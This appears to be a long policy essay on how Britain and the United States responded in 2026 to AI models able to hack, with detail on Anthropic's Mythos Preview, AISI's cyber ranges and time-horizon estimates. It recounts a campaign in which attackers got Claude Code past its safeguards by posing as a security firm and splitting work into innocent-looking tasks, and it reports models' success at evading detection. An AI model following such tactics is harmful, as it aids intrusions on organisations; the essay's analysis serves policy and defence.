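# Why governments respond to today's AI hacking models and underweight the systems that come next

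## The argument, and the model that prompted it

In 2026 AI models became good enough at breaking into computer systems that governments began treating them as a security problem. Claude Mythos Preview prompted this change. It was a frontier model (a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of ability reached at the time), which the American developer Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 but did not offer to the public. Governments responded mainly with measures against hacking. Several critics, who agree on little else, think those measures are designed for the wrong model. They argue that AI improves faster than laws and agencies can adapt, so by the time a measure designed around Mythos takes effect, companies will already be using its successor system (the model, or generation of models, that follows). The gravest danger from that successor may be something other than hacking,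 such as its use in making biological weapons.

### What Mythos Preview could do

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use, and an exploit is the code that uses it. Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), credited Mythos with finding thousands of vulnerabilities in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. These were "zero-days", flaws that the software's developers did not know about. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Another, in the video library FFmpeg, was 16 years old. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without detecting the flaw.

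The search took little human skill. According to *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's staff put a program and its source code in a container with no internet connection, asked Mythos in a short paragraph to find a security flaw, and left it to read the code, guess at possible flaws and run the program to check. Separate copies of the model searched different files, starting with those it had rated most likely to contain bugs, and a final copy filtered out findings that were real but trivial. A thousand such runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old flaw. Engineers with no security training left the model running overnight and had a working exploit by morning.

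Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, could already find serious flaws. It could rarely exploit them. Working from flaws it had found in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine, Opus produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. When the researchers reran the experiment with Mythos, they got 181. (The test left out Firefox's sandbox, a barrier that a real attacker would also have to get through.)

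Anthropic had not trained Mythos specifically to hack. Carlini and colleagues attribute its hacking skill to general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If they are right, the next dangerous skill could emerge the same way, and a developer may learn of it only by testing a model it has already built.

Nearly all of this evidence came from the company that makes the model. The company could discuss only about one percent of the flaws, because the rest had no patch yet. For some of the others it posted cryptographic hashes, which prove that it held certain documents on that date but not what they contained. However, outside contractors checked 198 of the bug reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), called the programme a "fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was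 better than other models at finding vulnerabilities.

He may be right about finding flaws, but Anthropic was more worried about exploiting them. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote that they were most concerned by the model's capacity to build complete attacks out of separate flaws. There is outside evidence of that capacity. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Mythos on a cyber range, a simulated computer network in which a model has to carry out a whole attack. Mythos was the first model to finish one of the institute's ranges, according to *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a briefing from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS).

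### Project Glasswing

Anthropic held the model back because it lacked adequate safeguards, such as trained refusals and filters, to stop a deployed model from helping with harmful requests. It planned to try out new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model first. In the system card, the technical report that accompanies a new model, Anthropic stated that the decision did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules on catastrophic risk. No law required the decision either. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* pointed out that no regulator could have demanded it and no government could have stopped the company from releasing the model.

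The one precedent was GPT-2, which OpenAI at first held back out of general caution and which turned out to be harmless, as the newsletter writer thezvi recalled in *Claude Mythos*. That case gives some support to people who distrust early action on AI.

A model withheld from customers can still be used inside the company that developed it. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos from 24 February, six weeks before the announcement, after a 24-hour review to check that it would not damage the company's systems. A rule that applies only at public release does not cover this kind of use, known as internal deployment.

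Anthropic gave the model to defenders instead of releasing it generally. Under Project Glasswing, eleven launch partners (including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase) and more than 40 other organisations could use Mythos to search their own code and open-source code for flaws. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. The aim was for defenders to find and patch flaws before someone else built and released an equally capable model. Anthropic was soon expanding the programme to roughly 200 partners, Tolomia (2026) reported in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*. On 6 October, Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into a broader scheme through which qualified security professionals can apply for its most capable models, including Claude Mythos 5.1. Within six months, Anthropic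 was thus offering vetted users the successor to a model it had thought too dangerous for general release.

It is hard to say how much the head start achieved. In its first progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 22 May, Anthropic said that it and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities, and that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to verifying and patching them. In November, the security firm VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger and counted 217 of 37,966 findings marked as fixed, only 15 of them since September (*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026). That figure understates the repair work because, as Cornelißen noted in *Glasswing* (2026), the ledger covers only what Anthropic itself reports to open-source projects and omits whatever Microsoft or Cisco quietly patch in their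 own products. But in open-source software, which often depends on maintainers with little money or time, discovery has far outpaced repair.

### The warnings of 2025

Frontier models were already getting better at hacking before Mythos. On expert-level challenges set by Irregular, an AI security firm, they scored near zero until mid-2025 and 60 percent by late autumn, according to Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*.

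Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published on 13 November, described a real attack. A group that the company believed was working for the Chinese state had used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, against roughly thirty technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers told the model that it worked for a legitimate security firm, and they split the job into small tasks that looked innocent individually. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign. The model's performance was some way short of Mythos's. Most of the break-ins failed, the model sometimes invented credentials, and it used no technique that was new to security practitioners.

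Within a fortnight, on 26 November, three Republican chairmen in Congress asked Anthropic, Google and the firm Quantum Xchange to testify (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony*, 2025). Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, appeared on 17 December (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). He told members that two years earlier models could not do most basic hacking tasks, and that they were now beating humans in some competitions. He asked Congress to give pre-deployment testing, which examines a model's dangerous abilities before its public release, a basis in law. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department, was doing this testing under voluntary agreements. Graham also wanted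 better channels for sharing intelligence about attacks, and more AI tools for defenders. Andy Ogles, who chaired the session, sounded convinced, and said the future is "coming whether we prepare for it or not" (IAPP, *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing*).

In February 2026 OpenAI rated its 5.3-Codex model "High" for cyber risk, the first of its models to get that rating.

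In response, Anthropic expanded its own detection of such misuse. A White House cyber strategy of 6 March promised to adopt AI agents to defend networks and disrupt adversaries. At the hearing, Representative Shri Thanedar asked for a ten-year extension of a federal law that protects companies when they share threat information, which was about to lapse in January. By April IAPS was giving the expiry date as September 2026, so Congress had evidently extended the law by some months. None of these steps gave the government a say over the release of a dangerous model, and it still had none in April. Congress had also called the hearing only because an attack had already happened.

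### The argument

The critics' case rests on four premises.

1. Governments act on a danger after someone has demonstrated it, and seldom before.
2. AI capability grows a great deal within the response lag, the time between the first evidence of a danger and the date a government measure against it takes effect.
3. Successor systems bring dangers of a different kind, which measures built for the present model do not cover.
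4. For some of those dangers the defence lead time, which is how long it takes to build protection after someone decides to build it, exceeds the warning that a demonstration gives.

A government that waits for demonstrations will therefore start some of its defences too late. Each premise could be false on its own. If later systems are only better at hacking, money spent on cyber defence now will also help against them. If every defence is quick to build, a government can wait for a demonstration and still respond in time.

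Governments have sometimes acted only after an incident, as the argument claims, but they have also sometimes acted before one. California's SB 53, a law that makes frontier developers disclose what their models can do, took effect in January 2026, three months before Mythos. The American standards agency NIST started work in 2016 on encryption that quantum computers could not break, when machines able to break existing encryption were probably more than a decade away. The claim that governments seldom act before an incident is therefore about as strong as the evidence allows, and the exceptions deserve as much study as the cases that fit it.

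The claim about growth compares a rate of progress with a delay. In IAPS's rough history, an AI model first found a previously unknown vulnerability in 2024, reported counts stayed in single or double digits through most of 2025, Opus 4.6 found over 500 in February 2026, and Mythos had found thousands by April. Such counts depend heavily on how hard people look, so researchers often prefer the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long a human expert needs. IAPS cites a British government assessment that AI cyber capabilities have a doubling time (the time they take to double) of four months, compared with eight months previously.

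With a response lag *L* and a doubling time *D*, the measured capability multiplies by 2^(*L*/*D*) before the response arrives. If the doubling time is four months, capability grows by a factor of eight during a one-year lag, but only 1.4 during a two-month lag, which is about how long the White House took to issue an executive order after Mythos. So the premise holds for legislation, which can take Congress several years, but looks much weaker for things a president can do by signature. It would fail entirely if the models plateaued, though Carlini and colleagues saw no reason to expect that.

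The best early evidence on whether later dangers will differ in kind is Anthropic's own assessment of Mythos. The company judged that the model might save even experts substantial time on known biological and chemical weapons, but that its weak scientific judgement kept it below the threshold for helping to make new ones far deadlier than Covid-19. Anthropic also looked for signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable AI systems that then help to build the next. It concluded that Mythos was not dramatically speeding up research, but held that conclusion "with less confidence than for any prior model". The premise would gain strong support if a later model crossed one of these lines, and would look weaker if better hacking were the only new danger in a run of successors.

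Even then, some present measures would fit better than others. IAPS's advice to policymakers in April was mostly about cyber security. It called for statistics on incidents, money for finding bugs in open-source software, and restored funding for a centre that helps states and cities. Very little of that would help against a pathogen. But IAPS also wanted more money for CAISI, and an office whose staff can test a model for one danger already has much of what it needs to test for another.

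The remaining premise is that defences have to start early. Vaccines and stockpiles of protective equipment plainly take longer than a software patch, and critics usually treat Mythos as the easier case because a few weeks of private access let defenders fix their code. But seven months on, most of the open-source flaws had no recorded fix, which weakens this contrast a little and suggests that long lead times are a problem in cyber security too. Evidence against the premise would be a defence that defenders could set up quickly and that held, such as safeguards inside the model that attackers could not get around.

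### Three versions

Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), two fellows at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, make the most modest version of the argument in *The Next Mythos Moments*. They expect surprises from future models, without claiming to know what those will be, and want a government with the staff and tools to respond. Without those, they argue, officials will either panic and impose a ban, because they have no other instrument available, or find that they can do nothing at all. They think the most likely surprises involve biological threats, a shortage of computing power, and open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, so users can remove the safeguards and nobody can undo the release. They recommend more technical staff at CAISI, methods for evaluating open-weight models that assume the safeguards will fail, and an early start on screening orders for synthetic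 DNA and monitoring for new pathogens.

They also warn of "governance by streetlight", in which officials regulate whatever they happen to find out about and developers learn to keep quiet. After watching how Washington treated Mythos, a company that found dangerous biological abilities in its next model might hesitate to tell anyone. Because this version of the argument depends on so little forecasting, it is the hardest of the three to refute, but it also gives only loose guidance on how much to spend on any one danger.

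Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, goes further in diagnosis and, oddly, less far in prescription. In June 2026 Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, worried that governments' early actions were "at least a year out of step" with AI's progress. Biological risks might soon follow the cyber ones, he thought, with serious risks from AI autonomy perhaps not far behind. He proposed mandatory outside testing of the largest models in four areas: cyber security, biological weapons, automated research that could speed up the other risks, and loss of control, where an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot readily stop it. The government could block a model that failed. Yet he also wrote that "we should design policies for the dangers that are emerging today", and he put off harsher measures until the systems call for them. (By November he was asking for more.)

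The apparent contradiction comes from the Collingridge dilemma. A technology is easy to control while it is young, but nobody can tell what its effects will be, and by the time they are known it is hard to control. Amodei had run into the first problem at Anthropic. He says that when the company wrote fixed safety requirements for models that did not yet exist, the ones that mattered little were very likely to take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks were missing from the list. Rewriting such requirements is much harder for a legislature than for a company. He therefore asked for transparency first, and for binding rules only when a danger had taken shape. This assumes there will be time to legislate before the danger does harm, and his complaint that governments run a year late is a reason to doubt that. Leicht and Phillips-Robins avoid more of the dilemma, because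 a trained evaluator is useful whichever danger turns up.

In *We are closer to AI extinction than we think*, published in The Spectator Australia on 3 May 2026, the British campaign group ControlAI accuses the British government of watching cyberattacks get easier while "ignoring the speed at which AI is advancing". It compares the situation to February 2020, when Covid case counts were still low in most countries. Governments and newspapers followed the daily figures, while epidemiologists looked at how fast cases were doubling. A month later much of the world was shutting down. ControlAI concludes that Britain should treat superintelligent AI as a national security threat and work for an international ban on building it.

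The analogy with Covid holds in one respect, which is that a small number today is no reassurance if it is growing exponentially. It is a weaker guide to what the growth leads to. Each new Covid case was the same sort of harm as the last, so anyone who projected cases was also projecting harm. A model's time horizon can go from ten hours to twenty without doubling any countable harm, and the claim that longer tasks lead to human extinction needs a separate argument. The growth also has different causes. Epidemics grow because infected people infect others, whereas AI has grown because companies kept paying for chips and researchers. Recursive self-improvement would narrow that difference, which is one reason to watch for it.

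The charge that Britain was ignoring the rate of progress also needs qualifying, because the British government itself estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every four months. IAPS had used that estimate in its advice to American policymakers.

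## Britain's tests of AI hacking ability, and what the government did with them

Britain had good information about how fast AI hacking was improving. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models for this ability since 2023 and publishes many of its results. By February 2026, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos, AISI had an internal estimate of the rate of progress. The British case therefore makes it possible to separate whether a government could see what was coming from whether it acted.

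### How AISI estimates a time horizon

AISI keeps a set of hacking exercises that it calls its narrow cyber suite. In each one a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system, using a skill such as reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code) or attacking a web application. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* sets out how the researchers turn the results into a time horizon:

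1. They give every task a length, which is the time a human expert would need for it. For over a third of the tasks they timed experts at work. The other lengths are experts' estimates.
2. They run each model on the tasks with a simple agent program, which lets it issue commands and read what comes back, and with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, so the cap limits how long it can keep trying.
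3. From the success rates they estimate the length of task at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. This is its time horizon.
4. They take the most capable models at each point in time and fit an exponential curve to their horizons, which gives the doubling time.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes. That means AISI would expect it to succeed four times in five at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if they are similar to those in the suite.

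The fitted curve is H(*t*) = H₀ × 2^(*t*/*D*), where H₀ is the horizon at the start, *t* is the number of months since then and *D* is the doubling time. The curve is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and a shorter doubling time makes it steeper.

AISI chose the token cap so that it could compare old models with new ones. Its larger simulations allow up to 100 million tokens, forty times as many. Recent models gain the most from a bigger allowance, so the 80% horizon understates what they can do. But without the cap, the best models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

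In November 2025 AISI estimated the doubling time at 8 months, at both the 50% and 80% success thresholds. In February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months, counting from the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024. IAPS attributed a slightly shorter figure, four months, to the British government. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than either AISI trend implied. AISI does not know whether these results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

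These estimates are less precise than they look. Only six tasks in the suite take eight hours or more, the longest takes twelve, and AISI has timed few humans on any of the six. Mythos completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time, and the sixth too once AISI lifted the cap. The suite was no longer hard enough to show at what task length either model becomes unreliable, so their horizons have very large upper error bars. The trend also rests on a small number of models, though AISI found that leaving out any one of them keeps the pre-Mythos doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

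Results from METR, a research non-profit that measures time horizons on software engineering tasks, give AISI's trend some outside support. Using those results, AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024, or 4 months with Mythos included. METR's tasks are different, so the agreement makes it less likely that AISI's trend comes from a quirk in its own test suite. It is weaker evidence that the trend will continue, because both organisations were testing many of the same models over the same short period.

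### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

To break into a company, an attacker has to look around the network, steal a password, move to another machine and repeat the process, often for days. AISI built its cyber ranges to test whether a model can sustain such an attack.

The Last Ones is a simulated corporate network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Mythos had finished it in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. It failed on another test network, Cooling Tower, which includes operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. Mythos got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, so the failure is little evidence of how well it can attack industrial systems.

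Anthropic later gave AISI a newer checkpoint, a later version of the same model, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. A developer can evidently improve a model substantially without announcing a new one, so a rule that applies only when a company releases a new model could miss such improvements.

Both ranges were soft targets because the model started inside the network, nobody was defending it, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. AISI wrote in April that it could not say for sure whether Mythos could attack well-defended systems, and it promised harder ranges with monitoring and live incident response.

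Zero Energy, the hardest so far, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, with help from the American security firm SpecterOps. In the earlier ranges AISI had planted a weak path for the model to find. This time it planted none. The network had separate domains for corporate, management and research systems, encrypted or signed its internal traffic, and ran software to detect attacks on individual machines. The model began with a connection to the network but no login, and its goal was the password hash of the research domain's chief administrator. (A hash is a scrambled form of a password, and on Windows networks an attacker can often log in with the hash alone.)

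AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reported that two OpenAI models had solved the range in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all twelve of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in eleven, with a fault in the test equipment cutting short its twelfth. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released a few months before GPT-6.2 Astra, never solved it. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. Henry de Zoete, who runs AISI, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

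The models also formed hypotheses about how the protected services behaved, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this way of working in its ranges before.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists caveats that limit how much this proves about real companies. The most serious is that AISI had misconfigured a router in the range, which let the models fake connections that seemed to come from inside the network. They could then reach the protected servers without first breaking into the machines that faced the outside. The test therefore does not show that either model can get through a well-built outer defence. The mistake alone was not enough to compromise the network, though, since GPT-5.6 Sol still failed.

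AISI had also switched off a group of Windows protections, including Credential Guard, because they worked badly in the simulation. Credential Guard is meant to stop attackers from stealing stored logins, a step that attacks on Windows networks often depend on. The systems lacked patches issued from September 2026 onwards. Unlike most companies' networks today, the simulated network was small and had no real users or cloud services.

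Nobody was watching the alarms, either, which may matter a great deal because a run of 15 hours gives a security team time to notice and respond. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* hints that the models have improved less at hiding than at breaking in. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 52% on evading detection, compared with 51% for Sol. Irregular also concluded that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. The same model then took over AISI's test network eleven times, although AISI called that network hardened. The two organisations presumably mean different things by the word, and AISI's router and missing Windows protections may explain part of the difference in results.

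On the other hand, the results may understate what the models can do, because AISI used no human helper and thinks that better supporting software or a bigger budget would improve the results. AISI also concluded that the results support OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for cyber risk. OpenAI reserves that rating for a model that can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems unaided, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. Zero Energy is decent evidence of the second ability but little evidence of the first.

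AISI ran all these tests with the models' cyber safeguards off, so a member of the public using GPT-6.2 Astra would not get the same help. But safeguards on open-weight models do not last, so the results are a fair indication of what help criminals will get once those models catch up.

### The arithmetic of delay

AISI took five months to build Zero Energy. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, the time horizon of the best models would have slightly more than doubled in that time. Legislators face the same problem over a longer period. The table gives the growth factor 2^(*L*/*D*) for four response lags, where *L* is the lag and *D* is the doubling time.

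| Response lag | Growth if the horizon doubles every 8 months | Growth if it doubles every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | 1.1 times | 1.1 times |
| 2 months | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |
| 1 year | 2.8 times | 5.9 times |
| 2 years | 8 times | 34 times |

Between November and February, AISI revised its estimate of the doubling time. Under the new estimate, the horizon would grow 34 times longer during the two years a law takes, rather than 8 times longer. The figure of 34 is uncertain, since AISI's range of 4.1 to 5.0 months gives anything from 28 to 58. These differences have no practical effect on official advice that takes three weeks.

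Over a two-year delay starting in September 2025, the horizon would grow from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes to about two hours on the slower trend and nine hours on the faster one. Mythos was completing every one of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more within months of its announcement in April 2026. AISI can't put a reliable number on Mythos's horizon, but on these tasks, most of the progress the faster trend predicted for two years seems to have come in well under one year.

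This illustrates how delay and growth combine. It does not forecast harm, and AISI warns that its curve is neither a prediction nor a law. The damage depends on who can get hold of the model, whether its safeguards hold, how well the targets defend themselves and whether the attacker gains anything, and defenders use the same models. Danger also may not rise smoothly with the horizon. The success rate on Zero Energy went from zero to 100% over a few months of model releases, and another doubling of the horizon could not raise it further.

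So far, cyberattacks have not increased as fast as the models' hacking ability. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported in September that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June, with no comparable rise in cyberattacks. This is evidence against inferring harm from improvements in the models' abilities, although victims may not know about an intrusion for months. At the end of November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said there was evidence that AI had assisted an attack on Britain's work and pensions ministry the week before.

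### Advice, and how far ahead it looked

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the intelligence agency GCHQ that advises British organisations on defending themselves, was considering future models well before Mythos. In January 2024 it published an assessment that assumed no significant breakthrough in transformative AI over the period it covered. The assessment added that this assumption needed regular review, since a breakthrough could change how attackers develop malware and zero-day exploits. Mythos later stood out for developing exploits. A later assessment, looking ahead to 2027, judged that keeping pace with frontier AI would almost certainly be critical to cyber resilience for "the decade to come". The newest in the series, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, extends the projections to 2028.

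Ministers were quicker to respond to Mythos than to legislate. In spring 2026 Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, and Dan Jarvis, the security minister, wrote an open letter to business leaders about AI cyber threats. ADS's *UK urged to take AI cyber threats seriously* reports that the government wanted company boards to take charge of cyber security and firms to adopt Cyber Essentials, its certification scheme for basic precautions.

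In June the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint statement to business leaders, *The AI shift in cyber risk*. They expected frontier models to exceed the industry's expectations and to transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote. They were looking ahead to models that did not exist yet, and six months later Zero Energy fell. But as cyber agencies addressing a cyber problem, they could only urge companies to act.

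The NCSC responded to Zero Energy on the day AISI published the results, about three weeks after AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra. Its response, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), was written for every organisation in the country. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarised the advice as taking systems off the internet if they do not need to be there, patching the rest within hours instead of days, and treating any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. The NCSC thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the latest models could break into some British companies, especially those without basic protections, but it did not think the results proved that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation today.

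The NCSC also expects open-weight models to reach comparable hacking ability during 2027, because AISI's work suggests that they are four to six months behind the frontier. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026, so that gap, taken literally, would put an open-weight equivalent between mid-March and mid-May 2027. Few organisations could replace their old equipment by then, though most could start.

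The NCSC acknowledged that little of its December advice was new. In April AISI had recommended security updates, access controls and good logging, and the December list consists largely of the same measures, applied faster and more strictly. This counts against part of the critics' case, because it shows that within cyber security, measures designed around one model can remain useful against the next. GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to Mythos, was much better at hacking, but an organisation that had prepared properly for Mythos had already done much of what it needed to do for Astra.

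They may not remain sufficient. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, so AI-enabled attacks would probably increase. In November the NCSC's *Cyber chief* warned of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years and blamed years of "tech on the cheap" for leaving organisations exposed. Replacing neglected equipment takes money and time, and the NCSC can only recommend it.

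### Inspectors without a law

AISI cannot require developers to let it test their models, so it depends on their cooperation. OpenAI gave it a version of GPT-6.2 Astra before release and let it test the model without safeguards. The Zero Energy results include no other company's models, although AISI expects to test some in future.

In his October 2026 speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, compared AISI to the factory inspectorate of 1833. Parliament had already passed laws to protect children in the mills, but they achieved little until the state appointed four inspectors to enforce them. The comparison is more awkward for the government than Narayan may have intended, because Britain now has over a hundred technical experts at AISI but no law for them to enforce.

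Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding regulation of the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. On 18 November 2026, more than two years after the election, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI. Their report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), lists ten gaps. Several are missing measures that a government would need to deal with a successor system: a legal right to examine a model before its release, controls on internal deployment, compulsory reporting of incidents, and the power to restrict or halt a deployment. The committee praised AISI's work but pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee any of these. It also does not settle what happens when a company thinks its model is safe and the government disagrees.

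Legislation could set conditions for selling AI models in Britain, but American and Chinese firms build most of the leading models, and Britain has no jurisdiction over those firms in their home countries. The legislation is delayed partly because people inside the government disagree about it. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described the government as struggling to settle how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

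On 12 October the government announced measures that went beyond hacking. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) covered preparation for serious incidents involving AI agents, which might spread faster than the emergencies governments normally plan for. Officials would also look at how to identify and report near misses. The government would consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, and the wider rules around it, to protect essential services from loss of control as well as ordinary attacks. The measures were partly a reaction to incidents that summer, when models from several companies had reached real systems during security tests.

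The announcement's most developed item was still about cyber security. Ministers decided to extend two pilots that had used frontier AI to find and fix more than a thousand potential vulnerabilities in government systems. Most of the other items were at the stage of exploring or considering what to do. The bill the government chose is meant to make hospitals, utilities and other essential services more resilient, so its duties would fall mainly on the organisations that an AI system might harm. A hospital can improve its defences and report an incident, but it can't require a developer in California to delay a release. None of the four headline measures dealt with biological weapons, although the head of MI5, the domestic security service, spoke the next day about rogue actors' interest in using AI to make them.

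By the end of November the prime minister was discussing the most distant of these dangers. AISI's two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, had written to him about AI in their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), dated 29 November. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported the institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. The day after the letter, Burnham told a parliamentary committee that countries must agree on a principle that humans always keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

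The British government has looked beyond Mythos. It set up AISI in 2023, when the best models could barely hack, and its agencies have published projections about later models since January 2024. It looked ahead on cyber security and gave useful advice within weeks. It has also looked ahead on loss of control, but so far it has mostly announced that it will think about what to do. Burnham hopes for an international agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. The NCSC expects that in the same year anyone will be able to download a model that hacks as well as GPT-6.2 Astra.

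## The American response to Mythos in the summer of 2026

The American response to Mythos in the summer of 2026 was almost entirely about hacking. Unlike Britain, whose inspectors had no statutory backing, the United States had a law it could use to take a model off the market within hours, although Congress had written that law to control exports. The Commerce Department used it against Anthropic on 12 June, ten days after President Trump signed an order that disclaimed any licensing of AI models. Over the same summer his administration delayed a release by OpenAI and wrote an unpublished procedure for reviewing new models.

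### From April to August

Trump had promised to keep the government out of the AI industry's way. Within hours of taking office in January 2025, he rescinded a Biden order that made developers share safety test results (Loesel, *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, 2026). By 5 May 2026, four weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the White House was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

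Officials disagreed about how far to go. David Sacks, an architect of the hands-off policy, opposed licensing because he expected it to lead to "regulatory capture", in which the biggest companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, worried about what Mythos could do to the financial sector, and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, listened to him. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) described a feud between Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, and Bessent's allies thought Cairncross was not moving urgently enough.

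The White House postponed a signing ceremony in May. Duque (2026) wrote in *What the new AI cybersecurity order signals for content licensing* that the order Trump signed on 2 June was narrower than many in Washington had expected. An earlier draft reportedly gave the government 90 days with each new model, and the final text gives it up to 30. Sacks also got a clause ruling out licensing.

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable was a Mythos-grade model with extra safeguards, which passed risky questions to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Members of Project Glasswing got Mythos 5, which lacked those safeguards. On the afternoon of Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring it to have a licence to supply either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, including its own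 staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for all users.

OpenAI had been showing its next model, GPT-5.6, to officials for about a month. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the company thought it might have to stagger the release, but did not expect the government to approve each customer and limit the launch to around 20 partners. The limited launch took place on 26 June, the same day Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to everyone on 9 July. On 3 August the White House said it had finished the review framework required by the June order, but would not describe its contents (Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

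| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the Mythos announcement | Days since the step it followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | 0 | |
| 2 June | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 | 56 | 56 (announcement) |
| 12 June | Commerce puts export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 66 | 3 (Fable 5's release) |
| 26 June | OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 to about 20 partners; Commerce partly restores Mythos 5 | 80 | 14 (export controls) |
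| 30 June | The government lifts the export controls | 84 | 18 (export controls) |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 generally | 93 | 13 (limited launch) |
| 3 August | The White House says the review framework is complete | 118 | 62 (executive order) |

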